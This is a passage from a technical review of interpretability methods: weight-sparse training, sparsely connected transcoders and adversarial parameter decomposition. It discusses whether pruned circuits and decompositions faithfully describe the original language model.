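The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense models with the same loss on the training data. When Gao and colleagues removed just the circuit for a task, the model did much worse on that task, so the circuits are at least necessary.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

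They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a four-layer sparse model to match a four-layer dense model, together with "bridges" that translate between the two residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. In part of the training, they started a run in one model, finished it in the other, and trained the output to match the dense model's predictions.

To test the bridges, they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have after a single quotation mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", had a weaker effect.

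The results cover only two hand-picked channels. They suggest that the models represent some of the same features, but not that the models connect those features in the same way. A bridge could translate a feature correctly even if each model computed it from different inputs.

### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme later replicated the main experiments on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. The researcher also found four signs that the circuits can misrepresent the model they come from.

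Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" instead of "he" after a man's name and "when" instead of "she" after a woman's. The circuit had about 30 units and was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task took about 10 units, so the nonsense task was harder, but there was no reason to expect the model to contain a circuit for it at all.

The second problem was that the pruned circuit left out a step of the full model, in which an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining units responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

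Pruning could also change a unit's meaning. One unit was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned one, so a label based on the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

The last test was whether the pruned circuits generalised. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. The pruning examples always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only this shortcut. When both names had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

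Gao and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires the model to still work when each irrelevant unit is set to any value it takes on real data. They defend using averages by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for a randomly chosen set of units, but pruning searches through a huge number of sets for one that helps.

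The replication set each removed unit to zero instead of its average, which usually gave smaller circuits. Its author thinks in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, so these failures may be more common in the replication than in the original study.

Normalisation also makes it easier for pruning to find small circuits. Removing units makes the activations in the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. A few units can then have as much effect on the output as many did before. Holding the divisors at their original values led to much larger circuits. With this change, generalisation to same-gender names improved in one model but got worse in another.

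None of this shows that weight-sparse training itself fails, and there is good evidence that at least one of the original circuits describes the full model. The bracket-counting circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors, and the unpruned model made those errors. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused errors, as the circuit implied. Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than a low task loss, because pruning didn't select for them.

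### Learned units with few connections

A second approach leaves the model alone and trains sparsely connected units to imitate it. Researchers tried an early version in 2023, fitting sparse linear maps between sparse autoencoder features. *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* applies the idea to virtual weights. Each feature may take input from only a few earlier features, so its pre-activation is roughly

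$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i M_{ji}\, V_{ji}\, a_i$$

where the mask $M_{ji}$ is 1 for the connections that remain and 0 for all others.

Unlike pruning by effectiveness, this method can change the units as well as the connections, so it could in principle learn the single "French" unit from the earlier example.

The early results are moderately encouraging. The transcoders become more accurate as they are allowed more connections, and many of the features and connections look interpretable.

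Memory is a major obstacle, because two layers with 10,000 features each have 100 million virtual weights between them. A version that uses less memory would calculate only the weights from features that are active on the current token to features that are likely to be active. To find the likely ones, it would first run the transcoder as usual, with each feature taking its input from the model's actual residual stream. The sparse connections would then determine how active those features are, but the sparse network could no longer run on its own, because it would rely largely on that first run to choose them.

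### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights of a finished model and looks for simpler matrices that add up to them. Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, introduced the main ideas, mostly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

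$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Each term $u_c v_c^{\top}$ is a subcomponent that reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The sum is exact because it includes a remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small.

A separate network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent on each token. This causal importance, $g_c$, runs from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every subcomponent by a mask

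$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, and the model's output should barely change.

Some of the values of $r_c$ are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible. The training loss measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from those of the original model. It also penalises high importance, with an extra penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

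This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD must count both as important.

The model has four layers, 67 million parameters and a 768-dimensional stream. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 important on each token. How well these reproduce the model depends on the masks:

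| Weights used | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The original model had a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the less important subcomponents matter quite a lot in total.

The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend on the model rather than the researchers' settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, 6,500 to 7,000 were in regular use each time. Transcoders, by contrast, kept using more features as they got wider. With standard training, VPD had a lower loss than transcoders at the same level of sparsity, but the advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective.

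### Why the components still interfere

VPD makes the subcomponents sparse but not the connections between them. To see the difference, write the earlier MLP layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix as sums, ignoring the remainders:

$$W_O = \sum_e s_e\, k_e^{\top}, \qquad W_I = \sum_c h_c\, r_c^{\top}$$

An earlier subcomponent $e$ collects the activations of several neurons, with weights $k_e$, and writes the direction $s_e$ to the stream. A later subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $r_c$ and passes it to several neurons, with weights $h_c$. The table of virtual weights between the two layers is then

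$$V = W_I W_O = \sum_c \sum_e (r_c \cdot s_e)\; h_c\, k_e^{\top}$$

Every pair of subcomponents has a virtual weight, $r_c \cdot s_e$. Their directions still share the same 768 dimensions, so most of these dot products won't be exactly zero.

If one subcomponent writes $A$ from the earlier triangle example and another reads $B$, their virtual weight is $-\tfrac12$, even if both are simple, useful parts of the model. VPD can switch off either subcomponent on tokens where it is unimportant, but the interference remains on tokens where both are important. If 30 unrelated earlier subcomponents were important on one token and wrote equally strongly, their combined noise in a later subcomponent would typically be $\sqrt{30/768} \approx 0.2$ of a full-strength signal.

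Interference also complicates VPD's test. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 0.3 in size, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition, they limit this effect by making the adversary choose one set of masks for a whole batch of text, so it can't tailor the masks to the noise on a single input. They accept that the unimportant subcomponents still somewhat affect the computation, but argue that leaving them out is usually worth it for a much shorter description.

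Bushnaq and colleagues come closest to reading connections directly from the weights when they study attention. A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent in the second layer interact strongly at short distances, across several heads. When they removed this pair's contribution, the heads stopped attending to recent tokens. This large interaction in the weights did correspond to something the model does, but the two subcomponents are in the same layer and aren't connected through the residual stream.

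For computations that span several layers, they used attribution graphs for single prompts, restricted to important subcomponents. These graphs don't explain what happens inside a neuron, which several subcomponents can push towards or away from its threshold. In a preliminary measurement, most pairs of subcomponents interacted little at the neurons, but a few subcomponents interacted with many others.

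### Is the sparse description true of the original model?

Weight-sparse training gives the most direct answer, because the sparse weights are the model's actual weights. If two neurons share no channel, their virtual weight is zero by construction, and nobody has to judge it unimportant. But this holds only for the sparse model, which few people would want to use. For a dense model, the evidence so far is the two edits made through bridges.

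Sparsely connected transcoders give the weakest evidence about how the original model works. Masking a virtual weight between two features doesn't remove the contribution it represented from the original model. A low reconstruction error shows that the transcoder can be accurate without the connection, but the model may work differently. Even ordinary cross-layer transcoders can leave out steps, because their sparsity penalty favours solutions that miss features in the middle layers, according to *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*.

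Parameter decomposition splits an existing model's weights into subcomponents that, together with a remainder, sum exactly to the original weights. But many other decompositions would also sum exactly, so the important claim is that the model doesn't need the subcomponents marked as unimportant. This is only partly true for VPD. Harmful masks found by a 20-step adversarial search change the model's predictions by 0.83 nats of KL divergence, and those found by a 320-step search change them by 40 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a good description needs, though they think a much better result is possible.

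Their experiments also show how much the answer depends on the test. For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the decomposition for this one prediction in two ways and then let an adversary partly restore the subcomponents they had left out:

| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her", others off | Probability of "her", adversarial masks |
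|---|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit looks excellent if we only check whether it gives the right answer. It also has a sensible interpretation. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another detects a verb that is likely to come before a pronoun. But the circuit leaves out the parts of the model that suppress other predictions.

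A second example shows that this isn't just an artefact of an unusually harsh adversary. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, the full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of attention subcomponents from the full model, this fell to 0.015. When they removed the same group from their pruned circuit, with everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed near 1, so anyone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the group doesn't matter.

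Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching off everything outside the circuit. Their test would also suit weight-sparse models. Researchers could restore random and adversarial combinations of the excluded units, instead of fixing them all at their averages, and check whether the circuit still works. The circuits would probably grow, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison with dense models to see whether the 16-fold advantage remains.
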